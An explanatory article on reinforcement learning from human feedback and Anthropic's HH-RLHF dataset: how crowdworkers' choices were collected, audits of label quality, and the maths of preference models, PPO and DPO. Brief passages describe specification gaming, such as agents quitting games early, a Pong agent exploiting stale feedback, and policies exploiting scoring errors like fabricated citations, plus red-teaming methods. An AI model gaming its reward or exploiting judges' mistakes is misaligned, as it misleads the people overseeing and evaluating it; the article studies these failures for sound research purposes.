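# What reinforcement learning from a fixed human preference dataset such as HH-RLHF achieves and leaves unaddressed

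## Why language models are trained on human choices

HH-RLHF is a public dataset of about 160,000 human choices, each between two chatbot replies. The AI company Anthropic collected the choices, used them to train an assistant, and released them in 2022. "HH" stands for helpful and harmless, the two qualities people judged the replies on. "RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge what a model writes and a training algorithm adjusts the model to write more of what they judged better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used this method on their own models. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so researchers have relied on Anthropic's free dataset since its release.

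### What a base model does

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the word that comes next. When given a request, it produces a plausible continuation, which is not always a reply. According to Fortune (2022), if a customer of OpenAI typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3, then the company's best-known model, it might well continue with more phrases of the same sort.

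A language model can fail to do what a user wants even when it is working as trained. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from safely doing what a user wants.

Even so, base models often have the ability to answer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave Anthropic's base models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, competent assistant, and the models continued in the same manner. They often avoided harmful behaviour too, although none of the 14 conversations showed an assistant refusing anything. Askell and colleagues still doubted that prompting would go far enough. For instance, a model that imitates an honest expert may imply that it can book a flight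 when it cannot. OpenAI similarly held that its own training on human feedback mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already had. That training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used for the original text prediction.

### Why developers ask for choices

One alternative to training on human choices is to write down a rule for good replies. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, normally starts from a formula for the reward. For many goals nobody has a good formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer can write a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often score well without doing what the designer intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning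 from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where this has happened, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

The quality of text is also hard to capture in a formula. Researchers on automatic summarisation long relied on ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote, but ROUGE tracks human judgement poorly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a scoring model on human choices and optimised summaries for that score. People preferred the results to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

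Another alternative is to hire people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Many developers do this first. But a model trained this way rarely writes better than the people it imitates, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that the usual training objective doesn't distinguish inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym. It also rewards the model for copying sloppy examples as well as careful ones.

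Askell and colleagues compared imitation with learning from preferences on a range of tasks. Learning from preferences did much better when answers ranged from worse to better, but the two methods performed about equally well when answers were simply right or wrong, such as code that either passes its tests or fails. Helpfulness in conversation is a matter of degree, so this result favours training chatbots on preferences.

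The reasons for asking people to choose between two replies, rather than score each one out of ten, are practical. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robotics tasks, a model trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than one trained to predict scores, but on Atari video games neither format was consistently better.

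### The method in three steps

Developers first collect comparisons, each containing a conversation, two candidate replies, and a record of which reply a person chose. They then train a preference model, which many papers call a reward model. It takes a conversation and a reply and outputs a number, which is higher for the kind of reply that people tend to choose. Last, they train the policy, the language model that writes the replies. The policy answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody reads the answers during this last step, which makes the method practical because the policy can train on far more replies than people could judge. The policy therefore learns only from predictions of human judgement.

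### Helpful, honest and harmless

The method does not define "better". Anthropic used a definition from Askell and colleagues, who called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, answers concisely and asks for details it needs. It may also redirect an ill-informed request, such as a request for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that statements it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. It is also honest about its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely declines to help build a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice.

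Askell and colleagues acknowledged that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. When a user wants help hurting someone, for example, being helpful would mean causing harm, and the best behaviour will be some compromise. They also conceded that people and cultures differ over what counts as harm.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced HH-RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They targeted helpfulness and harmlessness but not honesty, because they believed that techniques other than pure human feedback might teach honesty more efficiently. They did tell their crowdworkers, who were contractors found through online job platforms, that lying isn't helpful, so honesty had some influence on the helpfulness judgements. Beyond that, they largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They had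 chosen conversation as the task because people have intuitions about it that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into a formula, and a long definition would have made it harder to use those intuitions.

### A short history

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from comparisons to 2011, when two groups independently proposed working out an agent's goal from preferences between behaviours. The name RLHF appeared roughly a decade later.

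Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to modern neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked closer to the goal. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips without anyone having to define one. It learned from 900 such choices, which took less than an hour to collect. Across the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

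Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. With length held equal, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

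*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow general instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, and trained the model on both. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The paper notes that this procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

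Bai and colleagues published a month later. They dropped the stage of imitating human-written answers and trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers red-teamed a model, deliberately trying to make it produce harmful replies. The helpfulness and harmlessness choices together became HH-RLHF.

### Fixed datasets and fresh comparisons

As training changes the policy, its replies become unlike those that people compared at the start. Developers can keep using a fixed dataset of comparisons collected once, which Anthropic's paper calls "static" data. Or they can collect new comparisons of the newest policy's replies, retrain the preference model, and repeat the process. Data collected this way is known in the literature as "online" data.

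Christiano and colleagues found an early problem with fixed data when they trained some agents using only feedback from the beginning of training. One such agent, playing Pong, learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played very long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They concluded that developers should keep collecting human feedback as training proceeds.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of their experiments on the static part of their data, but in the last phase of the project they refreshed it by collecting crowdworkers' comparisons of replies from newly trained policies, which they updated roughly every week for about five weeks. They then tested whether the newer comparisons were better or only more numerous. They trained one policy on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, all of replies from the initial model. They trained another on the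 same number, drawn equally from the initial model, a version that wrote several replies and kept those that a preference model scored highest, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Quantity can't explain this result, because both policies were trained on the same number of comparisons, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, because a third of the mixture came from the version that selected its highest-scoring replies.

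Anthropic refreshed its data in 2022, but people who download HH-RLHF today get only comparisons between replies that Anthropic's own models wrote at the time. A new policy trained on these comparisons never receives a human judgement on its own replies.

HH-RLHF is widely downloaded. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and counted over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, report higher numbers by October 2026, with over 28,000 downloads a month and more than 501 public reward models.

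Most recent work uses the dataset's choices unchanged. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses HH-RLHF as a main test bed for cheaper ways of labelling data. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses 50,000 of the dataset's pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate preference model. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) combines the 2022 choices with Qwen3-8B-Base, a much more recent base model. Researchers also study the dataset itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a paper on models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, analyses some 18,000 of its examples.

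*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, is an exception. Its final training stage uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but none of the human choices. The policy writes its own replies and an existing reward model scores them, so the training signal applies to the policy's current behavior. The same reward model gave the original 2022 replies an average score of −4.23 if chosen and −8.41 if rejected, compared with 17.06 and 12.08 for Arena Human Preference, another public collection. These scores have no natural zero and the prompts differ, so the gap between the collections is only a rough guide to quality. Still, the reply a crowdworker preferred in 2022 may be a poor example for a policy that can already write a better one.

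### Four possible sources of failure

When a model trained on HH-RLHF misbehaves, the cause may be a flaw in this particular dataset. For example, Anthropic's red-teaming crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn, which steered conversations towards bad behaviour and left few examples of good responses later in the conversation. Bai and colleagues advised others collecting such data to have crowdworkers pick the less harmful reply instead. Better instructions and newly collected data would fix this kind of flaw.

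The cause may instead be a problem that any fixed dataset would have, however carefully people collected it. The Pong agent shows this clearly because its feedback came from the game's true score, which ruled out human error. The agent went wrong because training led it into situations that the early feedback did not cover. The remedy for this kind of failure is to collect new comparisons.

Fresh comparisons do not fix problems that come from pairwise human judgement itself, because if the same people judge each new policy, they can make the same errors about its replies. A comparison records which of two replies a person preferred but not why, and people sometimes prefer a fluent reply that is false to a clumsy one that is true. Kaufmann and colleagues note the worry that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

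Finally, the problem may come from training on visible behaviour at all. Even a judge who never made a mistake would see only the replies, and two models can write the same replies for different reasons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al.) raises a general concern in its closing discussion that its techniques may align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful biases or other tendencies that could emerge in subtler contexts. Checking for these tendencies requires evidence other than people's choices between chat replies.

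## How the HH-RLHF data were collected and what they contain

Every comparison in HH-RLHF comes from a live conversation between a paid crowdworker and a chatbot. The workers wrote the human side, so the dataset reflects what they thought to ask as well as which replies they preferred.

### A session from the worker's side

Workers on the helpfulness task used a chat window to ask for help with any text-only task, such as answering a question, editing a document or discussing a plan. For each message, they saw two replies, nearly always from language models with 52 billion parameters. They picked the more helpful and honest reply and continued the conversation from it. According to Bai and colleagues, a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

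The red-teaming task used almost the same screen, but workers tried to get the assistant to say something offensive or harmful. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), each worker first wrote a short description of the planned attack. The instructions encouraged creativity and discouraged obvious profanity. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from there. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each paid task consisted of five conversations.

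Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for asking workers to pick the more harmful of two replies. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so showing two gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a bad one. Each pick also produced a comparison for training a preference model. Bai and colleagues came to recommend asking for the less harmful reply, but in early versions of the task, some workers got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful reply.

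### How a click becomes a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply

Each comparison in the released data consists of two copies of a conversation that differ only in the assistant's last reply, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the helpfulness part, the chosen reply is the one the worker picked. In the red-teaming part, the worker picked the more harmful reply, so that reply is labeled "rejected" and the other "chosen". A developer can therefore train one preference model on both parts, with a high score always meaning a better reply.

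The reversal also affects the conversation before each choice. Helpfulness conversations continue from the chosen reply, so later turns build on the better answers, while red-teaming conversations continue from the rejected one. By the fourth turn of a red-teaming conversation, the assistant may already have gone along with the worker three times, and both new replies continue that conversation.

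In an invented example, a red-teaming worker asks for a fake excuse to get out of jury duty. One reply suggests claiming a bad back, and the other is "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question." The worker wants bad behaviour and picks the first, so the second enters the dataset as the chosen reply.

A model trained on this pair could learn that an assistant shouldn't help people deceive a court. It could also learn that apologies are good, that jury duty is a topic to avoid, or that pretending not to understand is a good way to respond. Only other comparisons can distinguish between these lessons. A reply declining to help and explaining why would have been better than either, but the worker had no way to supply one. Anthropic later let some workers edit a reply and stored the edited version as the better one. These edits affected less than 10% of the final batch of data, which contains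 no red-teaming.

Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest level of preference, so the dataset has no ties. All the other comparisons received equal weight, however strong the preference.

### Three batches of comparisons

Anthropic collected the data in three batches, which differ in how the replies were produced. The replies in the first batch came from the company's initial model, which it had trained to behave as if it had just read the prompt of 14 example conversations. For the second, the same model wrote several replies (usually 16) to each message, and a preference model trained on the first batch selected the ones the worker saw. The replies in the third came from the weekly policies.

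Bai and colleagues give rounded counts for each batch. *CLHA* (2024), a paper on another training method, lists the exact sizes of the public subsets.

| Source of the replies | Task | Anthropic's count | Public training set | Public test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | Helpfulness | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Initial model | Red-teaming | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
| Replies selected by a preference model | Helpfulness | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
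| Replies selected by a preference model | Red-teaming | 2,000 | no subset | no subset |
| Weekly policies | Helpfulness | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Weekly policies | Red-teaming | none | none | none |

The public training subsets closely match Anthropic's counts and total 160,800 comparisons, with another 8,552 held back for testing. Chehbouni and colleagues report the same totals in their audit. The only discrepancy is that the release has no subset for the 2,000 red-teaming comparisons of selected replies.

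About 74% of the public training comparisons concern helpfulness. The harmlessness comparisons all come from the initial model, before any reinforcement learning, so they contain no examples of how a model that has already learned to refuse might still fail.

Separately from the comparisons, Anthropic's public repository holds 38,961 red-teaming transcripts, which Ganguli and colleagues released. Each transcript is a whole conversation with a success rating, and some record attacks on models trained with reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had learned from Python programs. The transcripts also lack a kind of attack that they found in their own informal testing, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character.

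Researchers who report results on "HH-RLHF" do not always use the same data. Afzali and colleagues removed examples longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept 35,908 harmlessness and 34,873 helpfulness comparisons for training. About half of their comparisons therefore concern harmlessness, compared with about a quarter in the full release. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) examined a training set of about 76,000 comparisons in *Elephant in the Room*. These differences make results hard to compare, especially refusal rates.

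### The people who made the choices

Anthropic recruited most of its workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and these workers produced about 80% of the data. It invited US workers who held the platform's "Masters" qualification. It had also tried the general and international pools, but spot-checks suggested that work from those pools was considerably worse. Other workers came from Upwork, a freelancing site where Anthropic could pay by the hour.

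When Anthropic first reviewed its workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. It read their conversations, banned a few people whose work was very poor, and kept a list of "select" workers for regular tasks. The select group, including people from Upwork, came to about 30. Anthropic's researchers talked to them daily on Slack, including about difficult cases.

A larger group worked mainly on red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues count 324 people in the red-teaming effort, of whom about 50 made roughly 80% of the attacks. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Workers paid by the task earn more by working faster, and some saved time with templates. One worker asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a particular group, then changed the letter and the group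 to make a new attack.

The workers were unrepresentative of the public. Of the 115 people in the larger group who answered a survey, 94 were white and none was under 25. About two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. Of the 28 select workers who answered, 19 were white and 20 had a degree.

Anthropic gave none of these people a definition of harm, which Ganguli and colleagues considered too complex and subjective to define. To measure how much people disagreed, they had three other workers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the same five-point scale. Agreement among the four ratings, including the original attacker's, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. These ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't show how often people would disagree about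 a pair of replies.

Anthropic's researchers made their own choices on about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where choosing at random would give 50%. Bai and colleagues, who report the figure, describe this agreement as poor compared with similar projects, including those of Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues.

The 63% is a rough estimate. With 320 examples, chance could shift it by about five percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The figure also doesn't show who was right when the two groups disagreed. But comparisons that workers found nearly tied can't explain the disagreement, since Anthropic had already removed those where workers reported the weakest preference.

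### Why Anthropic screened so lightly

Researchers often check workers' labels by carefully labeling a small set of items themselves, mixing those items into every worker's tasks, and correcting workers whose answers differ from theirs. Bai and colleagues found this hard to apply to open-ended conversation, where each worker creates new material.

Bai and colleagues asked workers to review one another's conversations. But choosing between replies became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so workers who often took on difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. The models were also changing, which made the choices harder to compare over time. The researchers then tried using workers' performance as reviewers to predict the quality of their own conversations, but the results agreed poorly with the researchers' spot-checks.

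The researchers settled on a simpler approach, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. They could check someone's writing quickly by reading it. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more intensively checked dataset.

Both ideas are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Bai and colleagues did not test whether better writers made better choices, and 63% agreement is not encouraging. The wisdom of the crowd usually comes from averaging many independent answers to the same question, but in HH-RLHF the person who wrote a conversation normally made the only judgement on it. Training on thousands of comparisons may still cancel out one worker's random mistakes, but it will not cancel out a habit shared by the 20 busiest workers.

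Bai and colleagues improved their models without sophisticated quality control, and they thought the quality of their workers had probably risen during the project. If so, the third batch may differ from the first in the people judging the replies as well as the models writing them, so it is harder to credit the gains from fresh comparisons to the newer replies alone.

### What the conversations are about

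The helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the dataset have little subject matter in common. Chehbouni and colleagues used software to group the conversations by topic, and the only topic that appeared in both parts was ordinary back-and-forth between a person and an assistant. The helpfulness conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, and "oregano" is one of their most distinctive words. The harmlessness conversations are more often about digital piracy, relationships or alcohol, and contain many more slurs and crime-related words.

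The red-teaming requests also vary widely in severity. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted them into ten groups, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy, racist language and harmful pranks. The requests in one group had no clear connection to harm. One worker asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time only flows forward. Other workers asked about violent crimes. The dataset has no label for severity, so a developer can't easily give the serious cases more weight.

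Some groups of people come up much more often in one part of the data than in the other. Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the harmlessness part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more frequent in the helpfulness part. A model could therefore learn to treat the mention of some groups as a sign of a harmful request. However, only 6,724 of the 160,800 training comparisons, or about 4%, had a prompt containing any of the 50 terms.

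Chosen and rejected replies also differ in length. In the helpfulness part, chosen replies average 85 tokens and rejected ones 77. The averages that Chehbouni and colleagues give for the whole dataset imply the reverse for the harmlessness part, at about 39 tokens for chosen replies and 50 for rejected ones. The chosen replies in that part are the ones workers passed over when looking for harm.

Some comparisons contain nothing to learn from. Of the training comparisons that Liu and colleagues examined, 548 had two identical replies and another 54 had an empty reply, which together is less than 1%.

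### How harmless the chosen replies are

Chehbouni and colleagues also read a random tenth of the harmlessness comparisons, about 4,200 conversations, and labelled the chosen version of each. They called it acceptable if the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. They called it unhelpful if it was harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding. They called the rest harmful, because the assistant had answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group.

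Only 11.8% of the conversations were acceptable, while 44.5% were unhelpful and 43.7% were harmful. In one unhelpful conversation, a worker asked for a list of perverse words and the assistant replied with the placeholder "<one of the words from the list>".

In one of the harmful cases, a worker poses as a detective, asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man. In the rejected reply, the assistant proposes accusing the man of another killing as well. In the chosen reply, it asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from instead. The choice may be correct, but no one would want an assistant to give either reply.

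The way Anthropic collected the data helps explain these results. Red-teaming workers looked for the worse of two replies, and the other became the chosen reply whether or not they approved of it. Confused or empty replies were no use to them, so these often became the chosen replies. When the initial model produced two harmful replies, one of them still became the chosen reply.

Liu and colleagues found something similar by a different method. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to pick the better reply in each comparison, or to decline if both were toxic or harmful. Their "toxic" category included 903 of the 2,307 comparisons (39%) in the harmlessness test set, but only 18 of the 2,341 in the test set for the first batch of helpfulness data.

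The audit's overall picture is more reliable than its exact percentages. The paper's own authors labelled the conversations, and they labelled most of the conversations only once. When they labelled 400 a second time, agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For example, one annotator found a reply that criticised the Black Lives Matter movement as too confrontational acceptable, while another found it harmful. The overall proportions hardly changed with the second labelling, so the totals are more reliable than any single label.

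Their categories may also make the dataset look somewhat worse than it is. An acceptable reply had to decline or push back, but some red-teaming requests were innocent. An ordinary answer to the alphabet soup question, for example, does not fit any of the three categories well. The conversations also include earlier replies that workers picked because they were harmful, which could lead an annotator to label a conversation harmful even if the final reply was fairly mild.

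But the standard could be met. When Chehbouni and colleagues applied the same categories to the harmlessness examples in a small evaluation set for helpful, honest and harmless assistants, they found 62% acceptable.

Anthropic asked workers which of two replies was more harmful, and a worker can answer that correctly even when both are bad, so the figure of 43.7% is not an error rate. Such a comparison can still be useful for training a preference model, which only has to rank replies, because it shows that one kind of harm is worse than another. The chosen reply is much less suitable as an example to copy, yet many developers first train a model to imitate the chosen replies and only then train it on the comparisons. Chehbouni and colleagues did this too, and their models learned to refuse many safe requests as well as harmful ones.

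## How comparisons become a score and the score changes the model

Each comparison in HH-RLHF records that one person preferred one reply to another. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply the policy might write, including replies nobody has compared. Researchers derive these scores from the comparisons by making an assumption about how people choose.

### From choices to scores

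The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It gives every reply a score, r, and makes the chance of a person choosing reply A over reply B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance. If A scores one point higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so A's chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A two-point lead gives 88% and a three-point lead 95%.

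The chance never reaches 100%, which suits data in which people disagree and sometimes misclick. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives each reply's true score plus some random error, and picks whichever reply looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the chances match those in the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers had earlier used models of this kind to study how people tell similar sensations apart and how city dwellers choose transport.

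Under this assumption, only differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt matter. Adding five points to all of those scores changes none of the predictions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt. A score of 3 for a recipe and 2 for a piece of legal advice therefore doesn't show that the recipe is the better reply, because nobody compared the two.

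Gaps between scores also add up, so if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one, A must lead C by two and is predicted to win 88% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al.) cautions that people's real preferences may be less lopsided than this implies.

### Scores and Elo points

Anthropic tested its models by having crowdworkers chat with two of them at once and pick the better reply at each turn. It reported the results in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. Elo ratings also turn a difference into a win rate:

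Win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Elo(A) − Elo(B)) / 400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should win ten games out of eleven. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, with powers of 10 in place of powers of e. One point of preference score therefore equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 Elo points, and a lead of that size corresponds to a 73% win rate.

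The Elo formula in Anthropic's paper is missing a minus sign. As printed, it gives a model with a 174-point lead a win rate of only 27%. The paper's formula for preference scores has the correct sign, so the omission looks like a misprint.

Converting score differences into predicted win rates lets researchers check a preference model against human judgments. If the model scores a trained policy's replies one point above those of the starting model, crowdworkers should prefer them about 73% of the time. As training continues, the measured win rates fall below the predicted ones.

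### Fitting the preference model

To train a preference model, developers look for scores that make the recorded choices probable. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for each comparison:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so applying it to the score gap gives the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it grows as the probability falls. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen reply one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if the model scores the chosen reply three points lower.

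Comparisons that the preference model predicts wrongly have more influence on it than those it predicts correctly. Each comparison pushes the scores of the preferred and rejected replies apart, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected reply. The push is 27% of its maximum when the model scores the preferred reply one point higher, and 73% when it scores it one point lower. This speeds up learning when the labels are good. But a bad label has the same effect on the loss as a bad prediction, so a careless label that contradicts a good model has more influence than a sound label that agrees with it.

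The preference model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Anthropic built versions with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and trained each in three stages, first to predict text, then on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on the crowdworkers' choices. The last stage went through the data only once, to limit memorisation. The model takes the whole conversation as input and produces its score at the end of the last reply, so a reply with a useful opening and a false final sentence gets a single score.

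Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities predicted from the scores of Anthropic's preference models closely matched crowdworkers' choices on new comparisons of the same kind when the model had trained on helpfulness data alone. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. Good probabilities don't imply high accuracy, because many pairs are close. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used a public six-billion-parameter preference model trained on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. It picked the chosen reply in 69% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

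### How PPO changes the policy

Anthropic then trained the policy to write replies that score well. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that makes many changes to the policy and limits the size of each. The procedure repeats five steps.

1. **Draw a prompt.** A prompt is a conversation that ends with the user's message. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts from their comparisons by deleting both replies. They had a large language model write another 369,000 after reading about ten good human examples, so a model wrote nearly three quarters of the total. Policies learned about equally fast from either kind.

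2. **Write a reply.** The policy writes one reply, which Anthropic limited to 128 tokens in most runs. The stored replies play no part here.

3. **Score it.** The preference model reads the conversation with the new reply and outputs a score.

4. **Subtract the KL penalty.** The training program compares how probable the reply is under the policy with how probable it was under the starting model. It takes the logarithm of that ratio, multiplies it by a fixed weight and subtracts the result from the score. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved.

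5. **Update the policy.** If the reply earned more than expected, PPO makes it more probable, and if it earned less, PPO makes it less probable. The expectation usually comes from a value network, a further model that learns to predict rewards. PPO also limits each change. With Anthropic's setting, once an output has become 20% more probable than it was when the policy wrote it, a further increase brings no benefit in that update.

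The policy then generates its next replies with slightly changed probabilities. PPO therefore keeps training on new replies, even when the comparisons used to train the preference model are years old.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Anthropic's penalty can't have done much of either, because its weight was only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below a tenth of a point, the difference between a 50% win rate and a 52.5% one. Bai and colleagues say the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

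### Where the training is heading

PPO approaches its goal by trial and error, but mathematicians can write down the goal itself. For a single prompt, let old(y) be the starting model's probability of writing reply y and new(y) the trained policy's. Later papers call the penalty weight β (beta). The policy should maximise the average, over its own replies, of

r(y) − β log(new(y) / old(y))

Rafailov and colleagues set out the solution, which earlier researchers had also derived. Multiply each reply's old probability by exp(r(y)/β), and call the sum of the results Z. Dividing by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1:

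ideal(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise can be rewritten as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and this ideal one. Z does not depend on the new policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The best policy is therefore the ideal one, which gives each reply a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β).

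In a simplified example, a prompt has only three possible replies. A is the starting model's usual answer, B is somewhat better, and C is rare but has the highest score.

| Reply | Starting probability | Score | Ideal probability, β = 1 | Ideal probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.912 |

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three starting probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 1.75, gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, about 55 and about 2,981, so C ends up with about 91% of the probability.

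Now suppose C's score is wrong. Perhaps C cites an impressive source that doesn't exist, and a person who checked would rate it no higher than A, so its true score is 0. Gentle training at β = 1 still improves the policy, raising its average true score from 0.25 to 0.39, but hard training at β = 0.25 lowers it to 0.08. The average score from the preference model rises in both cases, from 0.35 before training to 0.81 at β = 1 and 1.91 at β = 0.25, so it can't be used to detect that hard training made the policy worse.

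A real policy can write far more than three replies, and a scoring error can make even a very rare reply common. If the table had a fourth reply with a starting probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 5, the ideal policy at β = 0.25 would write it about three quarters of the time.

At Anthropic's penalty weight of 0.001, the formula would put nearly all the probability on the single highest-scoring reply to each prompt. But the formula describes the policy that training would eventually reach, and a developer who stops earlier gets an intermediate one. Anthropic's policies never got that far. Because the penalty was so weak, the small size of the updates and the point at which training stopped must have been mainly what kept them near the starting model.

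### DPO, or training without a separate preference model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the ideal solution also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(ideal(y) / old(y)) + β log Z

A reply's score therefore depends on how much the ideal policy raises or lowers its probability. In the table, at β = 1, B's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.39, and the logarithm of 0.39/0.25 is 0.44. A's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and the logarithm of 0.40/0.70 is −0.56. The difference between the logarithms is 1, which is also the difference between the two replies' scores.

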